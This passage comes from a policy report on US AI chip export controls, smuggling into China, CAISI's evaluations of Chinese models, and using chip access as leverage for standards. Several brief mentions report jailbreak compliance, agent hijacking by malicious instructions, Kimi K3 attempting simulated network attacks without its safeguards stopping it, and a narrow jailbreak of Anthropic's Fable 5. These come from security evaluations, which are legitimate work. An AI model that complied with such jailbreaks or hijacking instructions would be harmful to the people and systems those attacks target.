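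Most of the known capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* finds that three sites there hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. A few inspections would therefore cover most of the known chips, which makes the rule easier to enforce. But smaller sites are harder to find, so the true concentration is probably lower.

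ChinaTalk puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's total in November 2026, but a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. Rented chips are often newer than Chinese ones and sit in larger clusters. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. The purchases would have roughly doubled the rented pool, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

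ChinaTalk also modelled how much the November rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of computing power, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. If BIS stopped half of it, the delay would be between five and six months. The delay in model capability would probably be shorter.

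Enforcement is the biggest unknown in this model. The exemption for recommendation systems could protect a lot of capacity, because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Licences could protect more. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some small operators might even find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new customers.

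The rule shows early signs of having an effect. A day after it came into force, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data centre company from Dubai, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase announced four days earlier. The number of American export-control officers stationed abroad is also due to rise from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's computing power at the time. Indictments and investigative journalism provide direct evidence for an amount close to the low end. Higher figures depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

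Trade statistics provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is suspicious because smugglers have a reason to hide where their goods are going. But customs offices also make mistakes and classify goods differently, so the gap doesn't prove that smugglers moved $3.2 billion of chips.

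The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Reuters reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. The Wall Street Journal describes an indictment, apparently in the same case, that accuses a company in Southeast Asia of sending at least $510 million of servers to China. The company allegedly showed an American officer who came to check its warehouse dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The case is continuing, and no court has ruled on these allegations.

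The evidence in the Megaspeed case is less advanced. American authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether the Singaporean company diverted chips to China, and the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. Megaspeed reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Companies in Singapore could legally buy those chips without a licence until November 2026, so the size of the purchases doesn't show that a crime took place. Megaspeed's placement on the Entity List doesn't show this either, because BIS based that decision on risk.

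Chips also reach China in smaller ways. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities were among the buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is therefore strong, though the biggest cases remain unproven.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first major comparison in September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps in hacking and software engineering. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with most jailbreak attempts. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions from attackers trying to hijack them.

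In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro took over that position in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Subject | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
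|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. CAISI estimated the lag by finding an American model with a similar score to DeepSeek's, which was GPT-5, released by OpenAI about eight months earlier.

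The result depends heavily on which benchmarks CAISI used and how it weighted them. DeepSeek nearly matched the American models on public science and mathematics tests, where its scores were already close to the maximum, but fell far behind on PortBench, whose questions CAISI keeps private. Developers can't have trained on those questions, but outsiders can't check them either, which matters because CAISI has a duty to promote American AI. CAISI reports that it chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, which rules out choosing them to fit the results. It ran only some of the hacking tasks, so DeepSeek's hacking score is partly an estimate.

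DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested a lag of about two months. However, CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that V4 was about three to six months behind the frontier. The company and the US government therefore disagree more about the size of the gap than about whether it exists.

In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models ran their own code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did so for none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

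K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. But anyone can download the model and retry a failed attack, so even a low success rate matters.

Independent comparisons also show a gap of several months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. In November, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag could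 grow to nine months.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

With only a sixteenth of the computing power, Chinese developers should be about 13 months behind, according to research that 80,000 Hours cites. But they are about 6.5 months behind. IFP credits distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, with closing roughly half of the expected gap, and compares the benefit to having four times as many chips. These figures are consistent because if each fourfold difference in computing power adds 6.5 months, a sixteenfold difference adds 13, and the equivalent of four times as many chips would halve the gap.

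Distillation is also a normal technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS (2026) distinguishes this from "adversarial distillation", which extracts a rival's abilities without permission. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months for this purpose. In July the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while avoiding detection. China has rejected such accusations. But Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models.

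It is much less certain that distillation explains the whole difference. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks people exaggerate its role. Chinese developers have also found ways to get more out of each chip, as Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told Congress in April 2026. DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods along with their models, so one company's efficiency gains soon help its competitors. A calculation that attributes to distillation everything chips don't explain would count these gains as copying.

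The cause matters for policy because American companies can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, but restrictions on American models will not stop Chinese engineers from writing efficient software.

### Why computing power still matters

A developer also needs chips to serve its users. ChinaTalk estimates demand at about 431,000 H100-equivalents for running finished models and 128,000 for training. A company that copies a good model cheaply still needs chips for every answer the model gives. Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe just to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

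Computing power may become more important as AI does more AI research. Suppose an automated researcher needs four H100s around the clock. A company with 400,000 H100s to spare could run 100,000 of them, while one with a sixteenth as many chips could run 6,250. Stealing or distilling the American model would give the smaller company equally good researchers, but it wouldn't let the company run more of them. The researchers' experiments would require additional chips.

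CFR thinks the gap may already be widening for this reason, and Anthropic makes a similar argument for tighter controls. A company with 16 times as many researchers won't make progress 16 times as fast, because many will duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. But if automated research speeds up progress even modestly, a shortage of chips will set China back more in 2027 than it did in 2024.

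### Did the controls cause the shortage?

The best evidence that the controls caused the shortage is the price of smuggled chips. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in autumn 2026. Nobody would pay more than four times the normal price if they could order from Nvidia. Enforcement has also had an effect. Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% when Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, after an American threat to restrict its supply, though some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

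IFP estimated that if Washington had banned all sales of AI chips to China in 2026 and stopped smuggling, the United States would have obtained 31 times as much new computing power as China. If Washington had approved the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the ratio would have been less than 4 to 1. In March, IFP (2026) estimated that the rule on H200s could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year.

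But the controls are not the only cause. Chan notes that Chinese start-ups also have much less money than their American competitors. *Full Stack* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, finds that the Chinese government has distributed chips inefficiently. To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing also told its companies to hold off buying H200s after Washington allowed the sales, so some of the shortage in 2026 was China's own choice.

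Opponents of the controls see that choice as evidence that the controls speed up Chinese substitutes. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, notes that Chinese developers had begun to run strong models on Huawei and Cambricon chips and to train some on Chinese chips. It links this to the controls, but the link it describes is a correlation. Huawei now expects to release its Ascend 960DT training chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

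China has also told its chip factories to get half of their chipmaking tools from Chinese suppliers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. American Affairs, a policy journal, attributes the drive for Chinese tools partly to the need to replace Nvidia and other American suppliers. Once these factories redesign their production around Chinese tools, they may not switch back even if Washington lifts the controls.

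The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that such suppliers tend to last once they emerge. It also argues that controls can't solve the problem, citing a Chinese model from June 2026 that was possibly as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and reportedly trained on Chinese chips. The description fits GLM-5.2, which did much worse than the best American models in the British and American tests. GLM-5.2 is better evidence that China can train a good model on its own chips than that China has caught up.

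Both accounts can be true. The controls can cause a shortage now and also help to create a strong Chinese industry later. The United States would then be trading future influence for a present lead, which looks like a good trade if the next few years decide who leads in AI, and a poor one if Huawei can supply the world by 2030. Huawei can't yet supply even China, which supports the controls, though a new industry would look weak at this stage even if it were going to succeed.

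### What would have happened without the controls?

Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought as many Nvidia chips as they could afford. They would have had little reason to smuggle them or rent them in Johor, and Huawei would have had fewer customers at home. China would still have tried to build its own chip industry, since Made in China 2025 predates the controls, but perhaps with less urgency. The gap in computing power between the United States and China would have been smaller. The gap in models might have been smaller too, although Chinese developers would have had less reason to develop their efficient methods.

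No one can observe how China would have done without the controls. Washington also changed the rules almost every year while AI spending grew enormously in both countries. Chinese companies kept using chips they had bought legally before each change, so the effects arrived late and overlapped. Epoch AI puts China's average lag at seven months, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the controls from these other factors, and the lag has not grown steadily as the rules became stricter.

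For claim 4, this means the controls have very probably preserved an American lead in computing power and probably added to the lead in models. Nobody can reliably estimate how many months they added.

### What is a lead of some months worth?

Many people in Washington want a larger lead over China before the United States regulates its own developers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked had a clear answer about how large it would have to be. She thinks the demand comes more from anxiety about China than from measurements, and could become a permanent reason not to regulate. A 30-day test would still fit easily within a lead of six or seven months.

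The main benefit for someone who sets standards is seeing dangerous abilities early. American and British testers had studied the best American hacking models before Kimi K3 came out, so they already had a suitable simulation and results to compare with Kimi K3's. They published their assessment one week after its release. Without that head start, they might have still been designing the test while people were downloading the model.

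The American lead is shorter than the two or three years it usually takes to get a standard through an international committee. By then, Chinese developers will probably have matched the models the standard was written for, and other countries will have had time to test those models themselves.

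## Can access to chips be exchanged for acceptance of US standards?

Claim 5 is that Washington can trade access to American technology for acceptance of its standards. This would give other countries a reason to adopt an American test, which China's shortage of chips does not. Washington has made several deals of this general kind since 2025, in which buyers have promised to guard their data centres, keep chips away from China, report on their purchases and invest in the United States. No published agreement requires a country to adopt American model evaluations in return for chips.

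### Control, diffusion or leverage

Of the three export strategies that Winter-Levy describes (control, diffusion and leverage), only leverage could trade chip access for acceptance of US standards. Under control, Washington would keep its best chips for a small club of allies, so countries outside the club could not get them by accepting American tests, and those inside would already have them. Under diffusion, American firms would sell to almost everyone, so buyers would not need to accept the tests to get chips.

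Supporters of control worry mainly about theft and seizure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 memo that AI could soon change the balance of power between countries, and that the United States should not put the data centres behind it in Gulf monarchies. A host government has physical access to the machines, so it could steal a model's parameters. If it thought a breakthrough was close, it could take over the site, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Supporters also worry that if more countries had enough chips to compete at the frontier, all of them would feel more pressure to cut corners on testing.

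Supporters of diffusion care more about who gets to a market first. A ministry that has built its services on Microsoft's cloud is unlikely to move them to Alibaba's later, because switching is expensive. They also point to American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow.

People who favour using chip access as leverage disagree about what to ask for. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted conditions on AI itself. A buyer might have to protect model parameters from theft, keep a registry of its chips, make data centres check their customers, and ensure its AI companies follow the safety commitments of the G7's Hiroshima Process. O'Keefe would limit the conditions to rules "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI". Others would ask for UN votes, military bases or a break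 with Huawei. Winter-Levy, writing just before Trump's second term, expected the new administration to prefer economic and diplomatic concessions over safety norms, and so far he has mostly been right.

American policy since then has mixed all three strategies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announces the November 2026 rule, commits the United States both to promoting American technology worldwide and to preventing the misuse of sensitive technology.

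### When would a country accept conditions?

A simple model helps to show what a bargain depends on. Let *V* be the value to a country of access to American chips, *p* the chance that Washington cuts it off even though it complies, *C* the cost of complying, and *A* the value of its best alternative. The country should accept the conditions if:

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *C* > *A*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that access is worth 100 to a country, compliance costs 15, and the best alternative, perhaps a mixture of Chinese chips and rented ones, is worth 70. With no risk of a cut-off, accepting is worth 100 − 15 = 85, so the country accepts. With a 20% chance of a cut-off, accepting is worth 80 − 15 = 65, so it refuses. The two choices are equal when the risk is 15%.

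This version assumes that a country that loses access is left with nothing. If it could switch suppliers late and still get 40, accepting would be worth 80 + 8 − 15 = 73, and the country would accept after all. A government with a Chinese supplier in reserve may therefore find it easier to agree to American terms. The State Department takes nearly the opposite view when it tells its partners not to join a competing group.

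Washington must also be willing to withhold the chips. If they will arrive anyway, complying only leaves the country 15 worse off. A country might hold out in the hope that Washington will drop its conditions. If it puts the chance of that at 60%, and would take the alternative if Washington held firm, holding out is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88, compared with 85 for accepting. Holding out is the better choice whenever the chance is above 50%.

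Washington is also limited in how much it can ask for. In the example without risk, the country gains 15 by accepting, so it will refuse any further demands that would reduce that gain by more than 15. If Washington also wants an investment that would reduce the gain by 10, only 5 is left for testing. A supporter of American testing standards therefore has to compete with every other American official who wants something from the same buyer.

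### Data centre security in the Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a worldwide bargain, since it would have required licences for chip exports to almost every country. A company that wanted to build large data centres abroad could apply for a special status that exempted it from individual licences. In return, it would have had to meet the computer security standard that the US government sets for cloud systems holding its most sensitive unclassified data, as well as rules on physical security, staff, suppliers and reporting. An American cloud company with this status could also have had no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the group of close allies.

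The government of a middle-tier country could also have doubled its national limit by signing an agreement with Washington to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security. This is a partial precedent for claim 5, but the standards mostly covered protecting chips and model parameters, and did not require anyone to test what a model could do.

The rule also shows why a country might hold out. The Trump administration dropped it days before companies had to comply, so a government that had quickly accepted the terms would have gained nothing. The November 2026 rule formally removed the country tiers, the control on model parameters and the special authorisation for data centres, according to National Law Review. BIS can still attach conditions to individual licences, but it no longer has a standard set of terms to offer every country.

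### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates has made the most complete bargain so far. Before the Trump administration, its leading AI company, G42, reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment while negotiating a partnership with Microsoft. In May 2025 the UAE and the US signed an AI cooperation framework. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), access to chips depended on the UAE's commitment to match its spending with investment in American AI infrastructure.

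In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that it generally reserves for close allies and partners. It cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support for the American operation Epic Fury, and its promise to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology. Emirati government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, as can eight American companies, among them Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries in the UAE.

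G42 and a related company, Core42, also have licence-free access, but only until 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To keep it after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), BIS would then consider American security and foreign policy, the applicant's ability to comply, and its record. Other Emirati companies can apply in the same way, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) notes that BIS has not defined the process.

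The expiry date matters because a seller loses much of its leverage once the buyer has the chips. A short approval lets Washington make new demands at renewal. In April, for example, BIS could ask G42 to show that CAISI, or an institute CAISI trusts, had tested the frontier models in its data centres. That would be a real testing condition, and BIS might be able to impose it without a new law. But it would bind only G42, and the UAE's government could still ignore American tests everywhere else.

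Saudi Arabia has a looser arrangement. The Commerce Department approved Humain's chip purchases on the condition that strict security and reporting requirements are met. Neither the detailed Saudi terms nor the full Emirati terms are public, so a private clause on testing is possible. But neither government has announced one, and Washington would have little reason to hide it if it wanted other countries to follow.

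### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, relies on government support for exports rather than permission to export. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government selects packages and can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

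Most of the program's conditions apply to the sellers, who must follow American export controls. The order requires each package to include measures to secure its models and systems, but it does not require the buyer's government to adopt any evaluation. IFP's proposal to add testing toolkits to these packages would fill that gap, but buyers could choose not to use them. IFP is therefore relying on the tests being useful rather than on American leverage.

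Cheap loans may be the better approach for poorer countries. A government that can't afford a large data centre gains little from permission to buy the chips for one, but a cheap loan could be worth a lot to it. Washington can also refuse a loan to anyone without restricting trade. Foreign ministers of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) took a similar approach in November 2026, announcing more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI infrastructure in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026).

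### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the State Department's main attempt to organise AI suppliers and buyers into a group. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025 to make supply chains less dependent on countries that might use that dependence to apply pressure. It covers minerals and energy as well as chips and data centres. By November 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the United States and the European Union.

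On 15 November, ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Britain. In the full text, which Tulsa Today published, they agree that they share the task of protecting sensitive technology (such as chips, the machines that make them, and software) and critical infrastructure (including ports, power supplies and communications networks). The Declaration sets no penalties, and its commitments are too general for anyone to check whether a member has kept them.

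The signatories also proposed five working groups, which will deal with:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

Testing could fit into the last of these, or into the first if the aim were to spare developers repeated tests in different countries. Six of the Network's ten members signed the Declaration, so the group has the experts to do it. But the Declaration doesn't cover model evaluation, and for now it would export supply-chain rules instead.

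Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to The Tribune. No public record of their signing had appeared by 5 December, so there were still ten known signatories. Days before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries disliked the vague definitions and the term "superintelligence", and feared for their freedom to regulate. A footnote in the final text addresses the complaint about the term by stating that for some participants, "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence". The concern about regulation will be harder to settle. Governments that hesitate over a declaration with no penalties are unlikely to accept American model tests as a condition of access to chips.

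### Customer checks in the November 2026 rule

BIS announced its remote access rule on the same day that Singapore and nine other countries signed the Declaration. The rule still required Singapore's companies to apply for licences to import advanced chips. BIS may well grant many of these licences, but a government deciding whether to join the next American initiative will notice that signing the Declaration did not exempt Singapore from the requirement.

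The rule exports a standard for checking customers. Anyone selling advanced chips to a foreign data centre must get and keep records of how the data centre screens its clients, including whether Chinese owners control any of them directly or indirectly. The seller must also warn the data centre that it needs permission from BIS if it later starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It may put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

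This way of spreading a standard differs from the one in claim 5. A data centre in Norway has to check its customers in the American way if it wants more chips, whatever the Norwegian government thinks. Washington could try the same with testing by refusing chips to data centres that host untested frontier models. It wouldn't need any foreign government's agreement, but it would have to find out which models each customer was running, which is much harder than finding out who the customer is. Such a rule would also stretch a law that some lawyers think BIS has already stretched too far.

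| Arrangement | What Washington offers | Main conditions | What it exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | More chips with fewer licences | Guarded data centres, limits on location, aligned export controls | Physical and computer security |
| UAE agreements | Licence-free chips for listed buyers | Investment in the United States, safeguards against diversion | Security and export control practices |
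| Saudi approval | Up to 35,000 advanced chips for Humain | Security and reporting | Physical security, as far as the terms are public |
| American AI Exports Program | Loans, guarantees and diplomatic support | Sellers follow export controls and include security measures | Security measures as part of a product |
| San Francisco Declaration | Cooperation and a place in the working groups | Joint protection of technology and infrastructure | Supply-chain rules, still to be written |
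| November 2026 rule | Continued supply of chips | Records of who controls a data centre's customers | Customer checks |

The nearest thing to a deal on testing is the Technology Prosperity Deals, which the United States signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea in autumn 2025. They call for CAISI to work with each country's AI institute on measuring advanced models, but they do not make chip sales depend on the results. Before signing, the governments already ran joint tests, and all three countries could buy American chips without a licence.

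### Whom can Washington bargain with?

Washington can use chip licences as leverage only where it requires them, and it does not require them for most of the countries whose acceptance would matter most. Britain, Japan, India and nearly all of the EU can import advanced chips without a licence as long as the buyer has no Chinese parent company. Of the nine countries that joined the United States in signing the Declaration, only Qatar, Singapore and the UAE face licence requirements as destinations, and the UAE has some exceptions.

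Washington could widen its leverage by requiring licences everywhere. The Diffusion Rule would have done that, and according to Morrison Foerster, both industry and America's partners protested. Threatening to restrict sales might also reduce support for American standards in countries that would otherwise have adopted them voluntarily.

### What could buyers use instead?

Countries have much worse alternatives to American chips than to American models. Huawei can't yet meet demand in China, so it has few chips to spare for anyone else. Winter-Levy made the same observation in 2024 and expected Chinese companies to keep increasing production. If the best alternative to American chips were worth only 30 in the invented example, the country would accept the risk of a cut-off as long as that risk was below 55%.

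Small buyers may have more choice than this suggests. Many of them need chips only to run finished models, so a modest shipment from Huawei could be enough for a ministry's translation service. In May 2025, soon after BIS warned against using Huawei chips, Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced a national AI project that would run on them, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Washington can therefore make the Chinese alternative less attractive as well as improve its own offer.

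The United States has much less power over models than over chips. Anyone can download the best Chinese open-weight models, which are only months behind the American frontier. If a free Chinese model were worth 90 to a country and an American one 100, the country would refuse a condition that reduced the American model's value by 15, even if it had no fear of being cut off. Countries also have reason to fear a cut-off, since Washington temporarily barred foreigners from some American models in June 2026.

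Buyers can also run Chinese models on American chips. This complicates any deal that trades chips for testing, because a country could accept the chips, promise to recognise CAISI's tests of American models, and then build its public services on Qwen. A useful condition would have to cover every frontier model in the data centre. CAISI already tests some Chinese models after their release and could supply those results, but a country might not accept an American agency's assessment of a Chinese competitor.

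### How have buyers reacted?

Malaysia, which is not a member of Pax Silica, has responded to American pressure by supervising chips more closely, first through export permits and then through the disclosure rules for data centres that The Vanguard USA reported. Malaysia has its own reasons to measure how much electricity data centres use, but the figures on chip imports would also help American enforcement.

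Gulf governments have been willing to give up a lot for chips but dislike waiting for them. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing used the long delays over the Microsoft deal as evidence that the United States was arrogant and unreliable. During the same period, Saudi Arabia, which also faced restrictions, expanded its joint ventures with Alibaba and invested in the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The tone in the UAE has been warmer since its promotion in July 2026. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* reports that the minister of state Saeed Al Hajeri saw the decision as recognition of the country's export control and compliance system.

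India signed the Declaration although it doesn't need American licences for its chips, so it presumably wanted something else. ABP Live's *Pax-Silica*, an Indian opinion article, discusses the group almost entirely as a chance to win investment and replace Chinese suppliers of minerals and manufactured goods. If the Indian government sees the group the same way, the United States would have to offer factories and contracts to get India to adopt a testing standard.

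President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines, another member of Pax Silica, called the group his country's best opportunity to join the global discussion on AI, and said that members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, "should not be only customers of AI". He was defending a planned 1,620-hectare technology hub against protests by students, farmers' advocates and Indigenous groups, according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026). Some of the students fear that the country will be drawn into the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Opposition like this makes it politically harder to comply with American terms, even for a president who wants to accept them.

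### Sell freely or set conditions?

The best argument for selling chips without conditions is that buyers may commit to another supplier while conditions are being negotiated. Conditions can also cause offense. An industry source told Winter-Levy that national limits on chips would work as a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much the United States trusts each country. Countries such as India and the UAE have taken some part in international work on AI safety, and they might stop if Washington restricted their access to the technology.

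Unrestricted chip sales would spread American models, which CAISI often tests before release, but would not directly lead buyers to accept American tests. Buyers would get some of the benefit of the testing without agreeing to anything. That testing would not protect them from the Chinese models they also used, and American officials would have no say in how they secured their data centres.

The argument for attaching conditions to chip access is that they have worked. G42 gave up Chinese investments and equipment, and Malaysia tightened its supervision of chip exports. Both concessions are substantial, and neither would probably have happened as quickly without the chips. Supporters would add that Washington should use this leverage soon, because it will shrink as Chinese chip production grows.

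But those concessions concern the chips themselves, so American officials can check them by counting servers, inspecting warehouses or reading customer records. A promise to accept American evaluations is much harder to check. A government could sign it, collect the chips and then let its regulators disregard the results. It would also be odd to trade chips for such a promise, because a government that found CAISI's results reliable would want to use them anyway to save the cost of its own tests.

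An offer of chips might still persuade a government that is unsure about American tests to try them, particularly if Washington asks for little in return. For example, it could ask a buyer to set up an institute that joins the Network's exercises, which would cost far less than the investments the UAE has promised. The institute would then help write the tests, and Marcos has asked for something very similar.

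## What happened when Washington restricted models as well as chips?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to AI models for the first time. It barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, which then went offline worldwide for 18 days. Two weeks after the order, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Restricting models gives Washington leverage over countries such as Britain and France, which can buy American chips without a licence. It also gives those countries a reason to depend less on American AI.

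### Why models are harder to control than chips

Unlike a chip, a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Most customers never have the file, because developers usually sell remote access to the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things a government might try to control: the model's weights (its trained parameters), its outputs, and access to the running model.

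A model's weights fit export law best, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But a control on weights would not affect someone in Paris who asks Claude a question, because only the question and the answer cross the border. It would affect some of Anthropic's engineers in California, because under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident.

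Outputs are less certain, since an answer that contains working attack code might count as controlled technology, but most answers plainly would not. Controlling access is the broadest option and the hardest to justify, because export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would change that.

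In restricting models, the Biden administration tried to control only their weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note that no earlier rule had put the weights of advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration dropped this category with the rest of the rule, so officials could not use it when they became worried about an Anthropic model in 2026.

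### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

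Amazon's security researchers then found a narrower one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Bessent, and the order followed about a day later (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). On the evening of Friday 12 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

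Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a public rulemaking. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off civilian users in Britain, such as a hospital in Manchester. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

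Neither provision settles whether letting someone use a model is an export. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a "release" if the technology isn't revealed, and Fable users don't see the weights. The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. Legion, a legal technology company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June, a week before the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

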